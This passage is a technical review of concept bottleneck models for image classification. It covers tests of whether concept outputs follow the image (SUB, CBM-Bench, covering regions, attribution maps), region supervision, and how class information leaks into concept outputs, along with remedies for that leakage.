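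### Artefacts that give the edit away

Generated images often contain faint traces of the generator, which a network can detect even when people cannot. In the crown example, these traces create a new shortcut because all the edited jays have the label "absent" and all the other edited birds have the label "present". A network could detect the species and reverse its answer whenever it finds traces of editing. This rule fits all 1,200 labels without using the crown.

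Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, describe the same problem with landbirds and waterbirds. If most landbirds in the photographs are on land, a researcher might generate images of landbirds on water to restore the balance. But then water in a generated image predicts a landbird, while water in a real photograph predicts a waterbird. They prove that no choice of generated images can remove every such link, because the real photographs still have the original correlation and a network that can tell which images are real can use it.

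Their remedy is to train the network on the two kinds of image separately, first on a balanced set of generated images and then on real ones. Telling real images from generated ones then doesn't help the network at either stage. The second stage can bring back the original correlation, so they also use methods that give more weight to rare combinations. On a dataset of faces where age predicted gender 95% of the time, training in two stages beat training on the mixture by more than 10 percentage points.

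Another precaution for concept labels is to run some images through the editor without changing the concept. A researcher could add 100 jays with their crowns repainted blue and 100 other birds with their crowns repainted in their original colours. The rule that reverses the answer for edited images would then fit only 1,200 of 1,400 labels (86%). A network could still rely on the species in unedited photographs and on the crown in edited ones, so the final test should include real photographs of unusual birds.

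Generated images can make a classifier worse even when they are balanced, because they differ from real ones in many small ways. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) reports adding 40,000 generated scan slices, balanced by age and sex, to different numbers of real ones. This made a disease classifier worse when there were only 500 real slices, but with about 20,000 it raised the average score across groups to that of a classifier trained on all 58,499 real slices. If concept training behaves the same way, altered images will help least when there are few real photographs.

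## Testing whether concept outputs follow what the image shows

Accuracy on ordinary test photographs is a poor measure of whether a concept detector's outputs follow what the image shows. On CUB it can even favour networks that ignore the details of the picture, because the usual test labels are the same species-wide lists used in training. Bader and colleagues found that people's answers for individual photographs agreed with these lists 82.5% of the time, while the outputs of a joint bottleneck agreed 96.9% of the time. Some of the people's disagreements with the lists were slips, but others were probably correct reports of a hidden or unusual feature. The test counts these reports as mistakes, which a network can avoid by outputting the usual attributes of the species.

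SUB can distinguish networks that detect attributes in the image from those that recite the species' usual attributes, because each of its generated birds has one attribute that is unusual for its species. Its two scores are S<sup>+</sup>, the share of images in which the model reports the new attribute, and S<sup>−</sup>, the share in which it does not report the usual attribute that was replaced. For a blue jay with a yellow crown, a good detector reports a yellow crown and no blue one. Simple strategies would score as follows.

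| Strategy | S<sup>+</sup> | S<sup>−</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the species and recite its attributes | 0% | 0% |
| Answer "absent" every time | 0% | 100% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Detect each feature correctly | 100% | 100% |

If a network reports attributes at a fixed rate regardless of what the image shows, its two scores add up to 100%, so either score can be misleading on its own.

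### Results on SUB

Bader and colleagues tested the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual 112 CUB concepts. In the table, "per photograph" means the model learned from the original labels for each photograph instead of the species-wide lists.

| Model | S<sup>+</sup> | S<sup>−</sup> | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
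| Independent, per photograph | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
| Joint, per photograph | 27.1% | 67.1% | 86.0% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 100.0% | 79.4% |
| Concept embeddings | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

People had little trouble with the pictures, but every model detected the new attribute less than half the time. Bader and colleagues point out that this is worse than a coin toss. The comparison is a little harsh because a model shouldn't be expected to answer "present" half the time when only about a fifth of the CUB labels are "present".

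The sum of the two scores is more informative. For concept embeddings it is 133%, so this model responded to many of the alterations. For the independent and joint bottlenecks trained on species-wide labels, the sums are 92% and 88%, so they reported the old attribute more often than the new one. The joint bottleneck reported the old attribute in 46% of the pictures and the new one in 34%.

The separate networks must have answered "absent" almost every time, yet they got 79.4% of the ordinary CUB labels right. Models trained on labels that also recorded the annotators' confidence tended to answer "absent" too, with an S<sup>+</sup> of 6 to 13% and an S<sup>−</sup> of 92 to 94%.

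### Memorised lists or unfamiliar pictures?

Bader and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised the attribute lists of the training species and output the list of whichever species the picture most resembles, as with the yellow-crowned jay. Labelling each photograph separately improved the sums to 106% and 94%, so species-wide labels seem to be only part of the problem, as blue crowns are still correlated with blue jays however carefully the photographs are labelled.

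S<sup>−</sup> was above 50% for every model, whereas it would be near 0 if the models always identified the species and output its list of attributes. A network that outputs such lists could still drop the old attribute if it misclassified the altered bird as another species. It might also output the new attribute for that reason, in which case S<sup>+</sup> would overstate how well it detects the change. Comparing all the outputs for each picture with the lists of all 200 species would show how often this happens.

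Wrong labels cannot explain the low scores, since people agreed with the labels so often. But the models were trained on photographs and might do badly on any generated bird. The classifier that helped select the species is some evidence against this, because it was also trained on CUB photographs and still recognised the generated birds. However, it may be more robust than the concept models, and the birds it classified had no altered features. A more direct control would be to run the concept models on generated pictures of ordinary blue jays. If concept accuracy stayed near 96%, the style of the pictures would not explain the low scores.

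Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and five similar models, which did not learn from CUB's lists. For each picture, the models chose either one option from a group, such as the crown colours, or "none". The best model chose the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. The six models chose the old attribute in 18 to 27% of the pictures, at least twice as often as guessing would. Memorised CUB lists cannot explain this, but a model that learns from many captioned pictures of blue jays may still come to associate the bird with a blue crown.

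### The replication in CBM-Bench

In November 2026, Alshami and colleagues repeated the SUB test as part of CBM-Bench, a set of tests for properties that accuracy does not capture. They used the six models from their comparison of class accuracy (three hard bottlenecks, an ordinary soft one, a soft one with an extra penalty, and concept embeddings) and trained each three times on a ResNet-50. The other tests measure where in the image the evidence for a concept lies, how consistent that evidence is, leakage, the match between outputs and concepts, and the effect of deleting concepts. CBM-Bench has a separate set of tests for models that discover concepts without labels.

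Every model except the one with the penalty had reached at least 95% concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs. On SUB, the six models' average S<sup>+</sup> ranged from 28% to 34%, and their S<sup>−</sup> from 50% to 61%. The S<sup>+</sup> of the model with the penalty also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points.

All six models reported the old attribute more often than the new one. Unfamiliar pictures alone would not explain this well, because they should make the outputs erratic rather than biased towards the species' usual look. Some of the bias may reflect how common the attributes are, since SUB is more likely to replace an attribute that many species share. Still, the replication makes the memorisation account more convincing.

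Concept embeddings lost their advantage in the replication. In the first study, they predicted 81% of the ordinary CUB labels correctly and had SUB scores of 45.7% and 87.2%. In CBM-Bench, they predicted 96% of the labels correctly, but their SUB scores were 32.6% and 52.3%, much like those of the other models. The two versions may differ in other ways, but we would expect this result if fitting the species-wide labels more closely makes a network more likely to output a species' usual traits instead of those shown in the image.

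Alshami and colleagues also varied the weight of the concept loss from 0.001 to 1. Higher weights generally raised S<sup>+</sup> and lowered S<sup>−</sup>, which suggests that their main effect was to make the models more likely to label concepts as present.

### Covering parts of the image

Another way to test a concept output is to find out which part of the image it depends on. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, covered part of an image and measured the change in each concept output:

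change = |p<sub>j</sub>(image with a region covered) − p<sub>j</sub>(original image)|

They averaged this over concepts, first covering the region that shows concept j and then regions that show other concepts. An output for tail colour should change when the tail is covered but not when the beak is. On CUB, they blacked out the area around a part, up to a distance of 30% of the image's width, but left pixels closer to another part unchanged.

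They did the same with COCO, a collection of everyday scenes where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, and with drawings that show a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes at different positions are independent, so information from other positions doesn't help a network predict the shape at a given one.

| Images and model | Own region covered | Other region covered |
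|---|---|---|
| CUB, ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, concept embeddings | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO, ordinary bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, concept embeddings | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Shapes, ordinary bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes, concept embeddings | 0.380 | 0.355 |

On CUB, covering the wrong part changed the outputs almost as much as covering the right one. In one photograph, hiding the tail left the predicted tail colour unchanged. Raman and colleagues also take the small size of the changes as a sign that the models hardly need the relevant part, but this is weaker evidence than the similarity between the two columns. If a perfect detector answered "absent" for every hidden part, only the outputs that had been "present" would change. These are about a fifth of the outputs on CUB, so the average change would be about 0.2.

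By the same reasoning, the ideal result for the shapes is 0.5 if the network gives one fixed answer for a covered position, because half of the answers then change. The ordinary bottleneck therefore did well on the shapes, but it did badly on a harsher test. Raman and colleagues kept a concept's own region fixed and searched for the changes elsewhere in the image that would move the concept's output most. In a seven-layer network with perfect concept accuracy, such changes could move an output from 0 to 1. For concept embeddings, the average change was 0.72. Raman and colleagues suggest that embeddings may help concept outputs stay local, but the covering test on the shapes suggests the opposite. The harsher test also allows images that no camera would produce.

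They give a theoretical reason to expect the problem when concepts are correlated. Suppose that a network already knows some concepts perfectly, and that s of their values are clues to another concept. Each clue is right with a probability of at least 1 − α when it occurs, and it occurs in at least a share β of the images. A network can then predict the other concept from the clues alone with an error of at most

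α + (1 − β)<sup>s</sup>

The second term is the chance that no clue occurs, assuming the clues occur independently. If each of ten clues occurs in 30% of images and is right 95% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 8%. A network could therefore get the tail colour right in about 92% of photographs without using the tail.

Raman and colleagues found that training on more combinations of concepts reduced how much a concept's output could differ between images in which its true value was the same. This held on CUB and COCO as well as on the shapes. The result supports the case for training on altered images, although the experiment did not use any.

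### Where the attribution falls

A black patch makes a photograph unlike anything in the training set, and the outputs may change for that reason alone. Alshami and colleagues therefore left the images intact and used attribution maps, which estimate how much each position in the image contributed to an output. Their main method, Grad-CAM, weights each channel of a late layer by the average gradient of the concept output with respect to that channel. It then adds up the weighted channels, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

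They scored each map with the energy pointing game (EPG):

EPG = positive attribution inside the annotated region / positive attribution in the whole image

If the map for "blue crown" has 3 units on the crown, 5 on the rest of the bird and 2 on the background, the score is 0.3. The table gives the range over the six models. Guided Grad-CAM combines the Grad-CAM map with finer pixel-level gradients, and input × gradient multiplies each pixel value by the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel. The last row is a baseline calculated from the average size of the annotated regions.

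| Attribution method | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26–40% | 11–17% | 6–7% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 53–68% | 20–23% | 8–10% |
| Input × gradient | 22–29% | 11–12% | 5–6% |
| Attribution spread evenly over the image | about 12% | about 7% | about 5% |

On Pascal-Part, most of the maps locate the concepts hardly better than an even spread over the image would, even though five of the six models got 96% or 97% of the concepts right. The higher scores on CUB are probably less impressive than they look. The CUB regions whose sizes Alshami and colleagues list are outlines of whole birds. If the scores use these outlines, they show only that the attribution falls on the bird, which is little evidence that the output for "blue crown" depends on the crown.

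The ranking of models depends heavily on the attribution method. On CUB, the bottleneck with the extra penalty comes last by Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM but ties for first by input × gradient. The rank correlation between Grad-CAM and input × gradient, where 1 means the same order of models and −1 the reverse, is −0.03 on CUB, −0.37 on Pascal-Part and 0.54 on PartImageNet. The scores are therefore a weak basis for preferring one model to another, though they do support the general finding that attribution is poorly placed on small parts.

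CBM-Bench also measures whether a concept's attribution falls on similar-looking things in different images. For each image, Alshami and colleagues average the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, giving more weight to positions with more attribution. They then compute the average cosine similarity of these averaged features between images that show the concept. Scores were 0.46 to 0.52 on CUB, 0.42 to 0.45 on PartImageNet and 0.34 to 0.40 on Pascal-Part. A model can score well by being consistently wrong, for example by always highlighting the whole bird. Alshami and colleagues think something like this happened, because the maps were fairly consistent but too broad.

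### Supervising the region as well as the label

A concept label tells the network that a blue crown is present, but not where. Yan and colleagues added the missing information in November 2026. Their model computes a reading w · a + b at each of 16 × 16 positions and averages the readings to get the concept score, so each concept still has a single direction w. Three further losses apply to training images in which someone has marked the region of a concept:

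- The matching loss is low when the average activations in the region are more similar to that concept's direction than to the directions of other concepts.
- The grounding loss rewards positive readings inside the region and negative ones outside it, leaving out the constant b.
- The hiding loss compares the original image with versions in which a region is blurred. Blurring the concept's region should lower its score, while blurring another region of similar size on the same object should change little.

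To test localisation, they placed a 90-by-90-pixel window around the peak of each Grad-CAM map and counted a hit if the window touched the marked region. On CUB, the window had to contain the marked centre of the part. The images are 224 pixels wide, so the window covers 16% of the image, which makes the test lenient.

| Share of hits | Best other model | Their model, no region losses | Regions marked on 5% of images | Regions marked on all images |
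|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS (objects) | 56.0% | 39.9% | 69.2% | 83.6% |
| Pascal-Part (animals and objects) | 59.5% | 35.6% | 86.1% | 89.7% |
| MonuMAI (buildings) | 64.5% | 49.2% | 78.1% | 91.3% |
| FunnyBirds (drawn birds) | 88.2% | 33.2% | 97.8% | 99.6% |
| CUB (birds) | 56.2% | 17.8% | 81.7% | 98.4% |
| CelebA (faces) | 91.3% | 64.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Comparing the model with and without the region losses is fairer than comparing it with other models, because Grad-CAM had to use a different layer for some of those. On CUB, the region losses raised the share of hits from 17.8%, about what a randomly placed window would get, to 98.4%. Species accuracy and the average precision of the concept outputs each fell by less than one percentage point, so these measures alone would not have revealed the change.

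Even when a map highlights the right part, the output may not depend on that part. In a second test, Yan and colleagues covered a concept's region with a plain colour and checked whether the concept's score fell more than when they covered an equal area elsewhere on the same object. If the choice of area made no difference, the score would fall more about half the time. These are the results on CUB.

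| Region losses used in training | Peak of the map near the part | Score falls more when the part is covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2% | 66.6% |
| Hiding | 23.5% | 95.2% |
| All three | 98.4% | 96.1% |

Matching and grounding moved the peak of the map to the right part, but the score depended on that part no more than before. The hiding loss did almost the opposite. A likely reason, which Yan and colleagues point out, is that the activations at one position can contain information from elsewhere in the image, so a high value at the crown may come from the wings. The result weakens the case for judging concept outputs by attribution maps alone, as the energy pointing game does.

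The hiding loss trains the model on something close to the second test, so some improvement was expected. A network could learn to lower its score for "blue crown" whenever the crown is hidden, but still give a high score to any visible crown on a jay, even a yellow one. Testing the model on SUB would help show whether it does this.

The method needs a moderate amount of annotation. With regions marked on only 5% of the training images (53 for MonuMAI, 200 for CUB and 2,250 for FunnyBirds), the model beat the best other model on every dataset. The CUB regions were squares around points that annotators had already marked. Once trained, the model needs only the image.

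Marked regions do not always help this much. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) describes a model that divides an image into parts and predicts each part's concepts from the learned example it most resembles. The model can be trained with outlines of the parts, which the paper describes as worth the extra effort. When Yan and colleagues trained it this way, only 46 to 73% of its peaks were hits. But on CUB, its scores depended on the right part in 83.7% of cases, compared with 67.7% for concept embeddings.

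Marking points takes less work than marking regions. Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, built a model that gathers information about each of 12 body parts into a separate vector. The output for wing colour can use only the wing vector. A loss pulls the attention for each part towards its marked point, where there is one. Marking about 27 photographs, or 0.5% of the training images, takes at most about 400 clicks, with up to 15 points per photograph. Training with only these points gave roughly three quarters of the pointing accuracy of a model trained with points on all the images. Species accuracy stayed within one percentage point of a fully supervised baseline.

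Ramachandram calls the link between an output and its part a structural guarantee, because no other part's vector can affect the output. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the part vectors come from the last layer of a vision transformer, where the activations at the wing may already contain information about the rest of the bird.

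## Class information hidden in concept outputs

Suppose a concept bottleneck model gives "blue crown" a score of 0.9 for every blue jay and 0.7 for every indigo bunting. Both scores correctly indicate a blue crown, but the class head can also use them to separate the two species, with a threshold of 0.8. The true concept value could not separate them, because it is 1 for both birds. This is an example of leakage, which is information about the class in a concept output beyond what the true concept value carries.

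The model relied on whatever made the jay's score higher than the bunting's, which could be the size of the bird or the background, but someone reading these outputs would conclude that it recognised the jay by its blue crown. Marconato, Passerini and Teso point out in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) that concept accuracy cannot reveal this problem, and in this example it is 100%.

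### Measuring leakage in bits

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of leakage and measures both with mutual information. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the class y. If y is one of four equally common species, H(y) is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the species. The mutual information I(c; y) is the average number of bits by which knowing c reduces that uncertainty.

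Let c<sub>i</sub> be the true value of concept i and ĉ<sub>i</sub> the model's output for it. Concept-to-label leakage is the extra information that the output gives about the class, as a share of the class entropy:

CTL<sub>i</sub> = max(0, (I(ĉ<sub>i</sub>; y) − I(c<sub>i</sub>; y)) / H(y))

Inter-concept leakage is the extra information that two outputs give about each other:

ICL<sub>ij</sub> = max(0, (I(ĉ<sub>i</sub>; ĉ<sub>j</sub>) − I(c<sub>i</sub>; c<sub>j</sub>)) / √(H(ĉ<sub>i</sub>) H(ĉ<sub>j</sub>)))

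The following table adds two more species and a second concept to the example.

| Species | Blue crown | Crest | Output for "blue crown" | Output for "crest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Indigo bunting | Yes | No | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Cardinal | No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Crow | No | No | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The true value of "blue crown" narrows four species to two, which is 1 bit of information. The output gives 2 bits for a jay or a bunting, because it identifies the species exactly, and 1 bit for the other two birds. The average is 1.5 bits, so the concept-to-label leakage is (1.5 − 1) / 2, or 0.25, compared with 0 for "crest".

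The true concepts give no information about each other, since half of the birds with blue crowns have crests and so do half of the others. But an output of 0.9 for "blue crown" means that the bird has a crest, and an output of 0.7 means that it has none. The output therefore gives 1 bit of information about the crest in half of the cases, or 0.5 bits on average. The entropies of the two outputs are 1.5 and 1, so the inter-concept leakage is 0.5 / √1.5, or about 0.41. Rounding every output to yes or no would reduce both kinds of leakage to 0.

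Real outputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so researchers have to estimate the mutual information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested a related measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), mainly on artificial data. Its stability depended on the classifier used for the estimate, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. Leakage scores from studies with different estimators are therefore hard to compare.

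### Why outputs leak

The first explanation for leakage was joint training. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage in jointly trained bottlenecks and suggested learning the concepts without the class labels, so that the class loss could not put extra information into the concept outputs.

Mahinpei and colleagues showed the same year that training the concept network first and then freezing it does not keep class information out of its outputs. They removed all the fours and fives from a collection of handwritten digits, trained a network on the remaining images to detect fours and fives, and froze it. They then trained a second network to tell from the first network's two outputs whether a digit was odd or even. The true value of both concepts was "no" for every image, so the second network should have got 50% right if the outputs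 carried only concept information, but it got 69%.

A soft concept output can reveal the class because it also reflects how close an image comes to showing the concept. For example, a nine, which is odd, may get a higher score for "four" than a zero, which is even, because it looks more like a four. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the score for "four" correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and that this direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

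Leakage gets worse when the concepts leave out something the class depends on. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent concepts, each present half the time. The class was "yes" if at least two were present. Any two concepts determine the class when they agree, but otherwise it depends on the third, so a classifier given the true values of two concepts can reach at most 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.875. A joint bottleneck trained on two of the concepts reached an AUC of 0.999. Each of its two outputs had an AUC of about 0.75 for the missing concept, whereas an output without leakage would have 0.5.

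Parisini and colleagues also list an overly simple class head among the causes of leakage. Suppose the class is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the true concept values can separate the classes, but small shifts in the concept outputs make them separable.

| Concepts present | First output | Second output | Sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | No |
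| First only | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Second only | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | No |

Every output is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is perfect. A threshold of 1.3 on the sum of the outputs also gets every class right.

Parisini and colleagues also compared different weights for the concept loss, using a class that is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. Even with a weight of 1, the output for the first concept varied with the second concept and the class. With a weight of 0.01, it followed the class more closely than the first concept.

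### Swapping concept predictors between two models

An experiment with the CUB birds suggests that different networks can hide extra information in similar enough ways that a class head trained with one network's outputs can use another's. The experiment used labels for individual photographs instead of species-wide lists. Joint bottlenecks identified about 70% of the birds, compared with about 40% for sequential ones, so much of the joint models' accuracy probably came from leakage. Two joint models started from the same ImageNet network, with new concept and class heads, and were trained separately. From some point on, each class head received the other model's concept outputs half of the time, which hardly affected accuracy.

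The similarity seems to come from the shared starting point. Two networks that started from random weights did not encode the extra information in the same way, although they were also much less accurate. Weighting the concept loss differently also reduced the similarity. The outputs of joint models differed most from those of a sequential model on concepts with nearly the same true value in every photograph. These concepts carry little information about the species, which leaves more room for other information.

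Swapping outputs between models therefore seems unlikely to help. Mixing the outputs of two models does not scramble the extra information if both encode it in the same way. If they encode it differently, the class head may learn to identify which model an output came from, which a small network could do with 82 to 98% accuracy in the pairs tested.

### The gap on PartImageNet

The clearest recent case of leakage is the PartImageNet result in CBM-Bench. In tests by Alshami and colleagues, soft bottlenecks reached 71 to 75% class accuracy, although the true values of the 40 concepts support only about 12%. Hard bottlenecks reached 9 to 10%, below that limit. If the 158 classes were equally common, a 12% limit would be consistent with the concepts sorting them into about 19 groups, with a guess within each group.

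By the CTL measure, the hard models had almost no leakage on any of the three datasets. The soft models had more, especially on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. Alshami and colleagues suggest that high concept accuracy limits how much information the soft outputs can leak, but the gap in class accuracy shows that this limit is not very strict.

One reason is that the score averages over individual concepts. Identifying one of 158 equally common classes takes 7.3 bits. An average CTL of 0.02 corresponds to only 0.15 bits per output, but 40 outputs could together leak up to 5.8 bits if no two of them leaked the same information.

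CBM-Bench also measures purity, which is high if each true concept matches one output much better than any other. Alshami and colleagues compare each concept with each output by their variation of information, which is the uncertainty that remains about either one when the other is known. They convert this into an agreement score, then average over concepts:

purity = average of (best agreement − second-best agreement)

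Hard models were purer than soft ones on all three datasets. The formula has two weaknesses. It does not require the best match to be the output named after the concept, so a model that swapped "crest" and "blue crown" could still get a high score. It also penalises accurate outputs when the concepts are correlated, because the second-best match is then good too.

### Testing the whole bottleneck

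Several tests use all the outputs at once, which avoids the problem of adding up small leaks. Debole and colleagues order the concepts from the least to the most correlated with the class. They train one linear classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the model's outputs for the same concepts. The least correlated concepts should be poor predictors of the class, so if the second classifier does much better, the outputs leak class information. They repeat this with more concepts and average the gaps in performance to get a score, which is zero only if the outputs never do better than the true values.

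Park retrained models after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels stay correlated with each other but contain no information about the image or its class, so a model with no leakage should classify images no better than guessing. Park's own model, a hard bottleneck, showed no sign of leakage. A label-free model, which is trained on CLIP's concept scores and has continuous concept outputs, leaked strongly.

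The simplest test for hidden class information is to round the concept outputs to yes or no. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a bottleneck on their robot pictures with concept labels from CLIP. When they replaced its outputs with the correct values, class accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6%. Replacing them with the model's own rounded outputs lowered accuracy by a similar amount. Rounding had not changed any yes-or-no prediction, so the class head must have used the exact values. But with the true concepts of the labelling rule, correct values helped more than the model's own rounded outputs did.

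### Why random concepts work

Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced a bottleneck's learned weights with random ones and found that it could still reach high class accuracy, even though its concepts then meant nothing. Their explanation is that the class head can use the concept outputs to reconstruct the network's original activations.

Suppose a layer has two activations, a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub>, and the score for "blue jay" is their sum. Two meaningless concepts might have the outputs

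s<sub>1</sub> = 2a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> = a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>2</sub>

Neither output says anything about a nameable property, but

a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub> = (2s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>2</sub>) / 3

A class head with the weights 2/3 and −1/3 therefore gives exactly the original score. Training will find such weights because they reduce the class loss.

In a real network this does not take one random concept per activation. The activations for natural images usually vary in far fewer directions than there are activations. Suppose they all lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, so that a = Uz, where the columns of U span the subspace and z is a list of m numbers. If P contains the random weights and σ is an invertible function that squeezes the outputs into a fixed range, the outputs are c = σ(Pa). With at least m random concepts, the class head can recover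 the activations exactly:

a = U (PU)<sup>†</sup> σ<sup>−1</sup>(c)

Here σ<sup>−1</sup> undoes the squeezing and † marks the pseudoinverse, which solves the remaining linear equations for z. The head then applies the original classifier to a. If the activations lie on a curved surface instead, a theorem about random projections guarantees that enough projections roughly preserve the distances between points, which a flexible class head can use.

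Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the argument on CIFAR-100 with a frozen CLIP network. With more random concepts, they could reconstruct the activations more accurately, and class accuracy was higher. Bottlenecks with concepts from Broden, the knowledge base ConceptNet and the language model GPT-3 did only slightly better than bottlenecks with the same number of random concepts.

Mahinpei and colleagues had made a similar comparison with handwritten digits. They defined each concept by a random flat boundary that divided the images into two groups. One network used the true yes-or-no values of these concepts to predict whether a digit was even, and another used soft outputs.

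| Number of random concepts | Yes-or-no values | Soft outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network reached 99% accuracy from the pixels. Soft outputs always predicted the class better than yes-or-no values did, and their advantage grew with the number of concepts. The yes-or-no values still predicted the class far better than guessing. By the formulas above, this is not leakage, because the true values themselves carry the class information. But nobody would accept these concepts as an explanation, so removing leakage does not make concepts meaningful.

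### Remedies and their price

The most effective remedy is to pass only yes-or-no concept values to the class head. This doesn't reduce class accuracy on CUB, where the concepts are nearly enough to identify the species, but it eliminates almost all of it on PartImageNet. No other remedy can avoid this trade-off completely, because a class head that receives only the true concepts can't be more accurate than those concepts allow.

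A side channel gives the class head the information that the concepts lack, so the concept outputs do not have to carry it. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed this in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). The drawback, according to *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, is that part of each prediction bypasses the concepts and goes unexplained.

The concept outputs may also keep leaking information. In the experiment with three concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled third output for the missing concept. This output did not reliably learn the concept, and the two labelled outputs still predicted it with an AUC of nearly 0.7, down from 0.75. Nothing in the loss favours encoding the information in the new output rather than in the labelled ones.

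An information penalty acts on the outputs directly. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* estimates the mutual information with smooth curves, so that it has a gradient, and adds the square of the leakage to the loss:

L<sub>leak</sub> = ((I(ĉ<sub>i</sub>; y) − I(c<sub>i</sub>; y)) / H(y))²

Squaring also penalises an output that carries less information about the class than the true concept does. The model combines the penalty with a class head that can fit a curve, rather than a single weight, to each concept output. The table shows results for 15 CUB species with two sizes of CLIP. The model with a temporary side channel uses that channel only during training.

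| Model | Class accuracy, smaller CLIP | Leakage (CTL) | Class accuracy, larger CLIP | Leakage (CTL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 91.3% | none | 95.8% | none |
| Independent bottleneck | 66.2% | 0.032 | 72.3% | 0.025 |
| Temporary side channel | 70.2% | 0.029 | 77.8% | 0.065 |
| Penalty and flexible class head | 79.3% | 0.026 | 85.3% | 0.045 |

The penalised model was the most accurate bottleneck, but was 10 to 12 percentage points less accurate than a network without a bottleneck. With the larger CLIP, it also leaked more than the independent bottleneck and predicted the concepts less accurately. The results may not apply to ordinary photographs, because the networks also received a text description of each bird, generated from its attributes.

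The penalty lowered class accuracy much less for news articles with pictures, from 98.2% to 98.0%, while reducing leakage from 0.279 to 0.075. That task had four classes and 195 concepts, so the concepts probably contained nearly all the information the class head needed.

The independent bottleneck's score is above zero even though its concept outputs were trained without class labels. This agrees with the experiment on odd and even digits.

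### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Concept sets are rarely complete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. Without leakage, a model trained on an incomplete set must be inaccurate, and few people would use it.

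Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the part of the representation outside the named concepts contains all the class information that is in the image but missing from the concepts. The second, localisation, is that whatever each concept contributes to predicting the class stays in the part of the representation that changes when a person corrects that concept. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a class loss term to the training loss, computed after replacing all the concept outputs with their true values. This term trains the class head to make good use of correct concepts.

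In the main test, models learned the CUB species with only 22 concepts. One model, trained with the extra term, had a side channel of 500 unlabelled activations alongside its concept outputs. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck, and predicted the concepts about as well (average AUC 93.7% and 93.9%). Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models' class heads. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, nearly as many as for two independent bottlenecks from different training runs (4.5). Without the extra term, 2.0 matched.

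The large gain in accuracy is a strong argument against insisting on zero leakage when the concepts are incomplete. The comparison of weights is less convincing, because five hundred small weights can together have more effect than five large ones, and the size of a weight also depends on the scale of the activation it multiplies. Something outside the 22 concepts must account for much of the 26-point difference in accuracy, and the explanation omits it.

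Espinosa Zarlenga replies to this type of objection that a partial explanation is still useful, and that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain the class from an incomplete set of concepts. The second point is true of the bird's species, but the 22 concepts do fully explain the decisions of an independent bottleneck with hard outputs, including the many wrong ones, because it predicts the class from them alone. Which model is better depends on whether the user needs to know the species or why the model gave its answer.

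The example also justifies less than the title suggests. Its extra information is in a separate channel, and anyone can see that the channel exists. Hiding class information in the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 for "blue crown" is harder to defend, because it misleads people about what a named output means.

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues published a reply, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, with Espinosa Zarlenga as one of the authors. They prove that the two conditions do not guarantee that correcting a concept helps. In their construction, the concept output is wrong in a share p of the images, localisation holds exactly, and the side channel falls short of sufficiency by only

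−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

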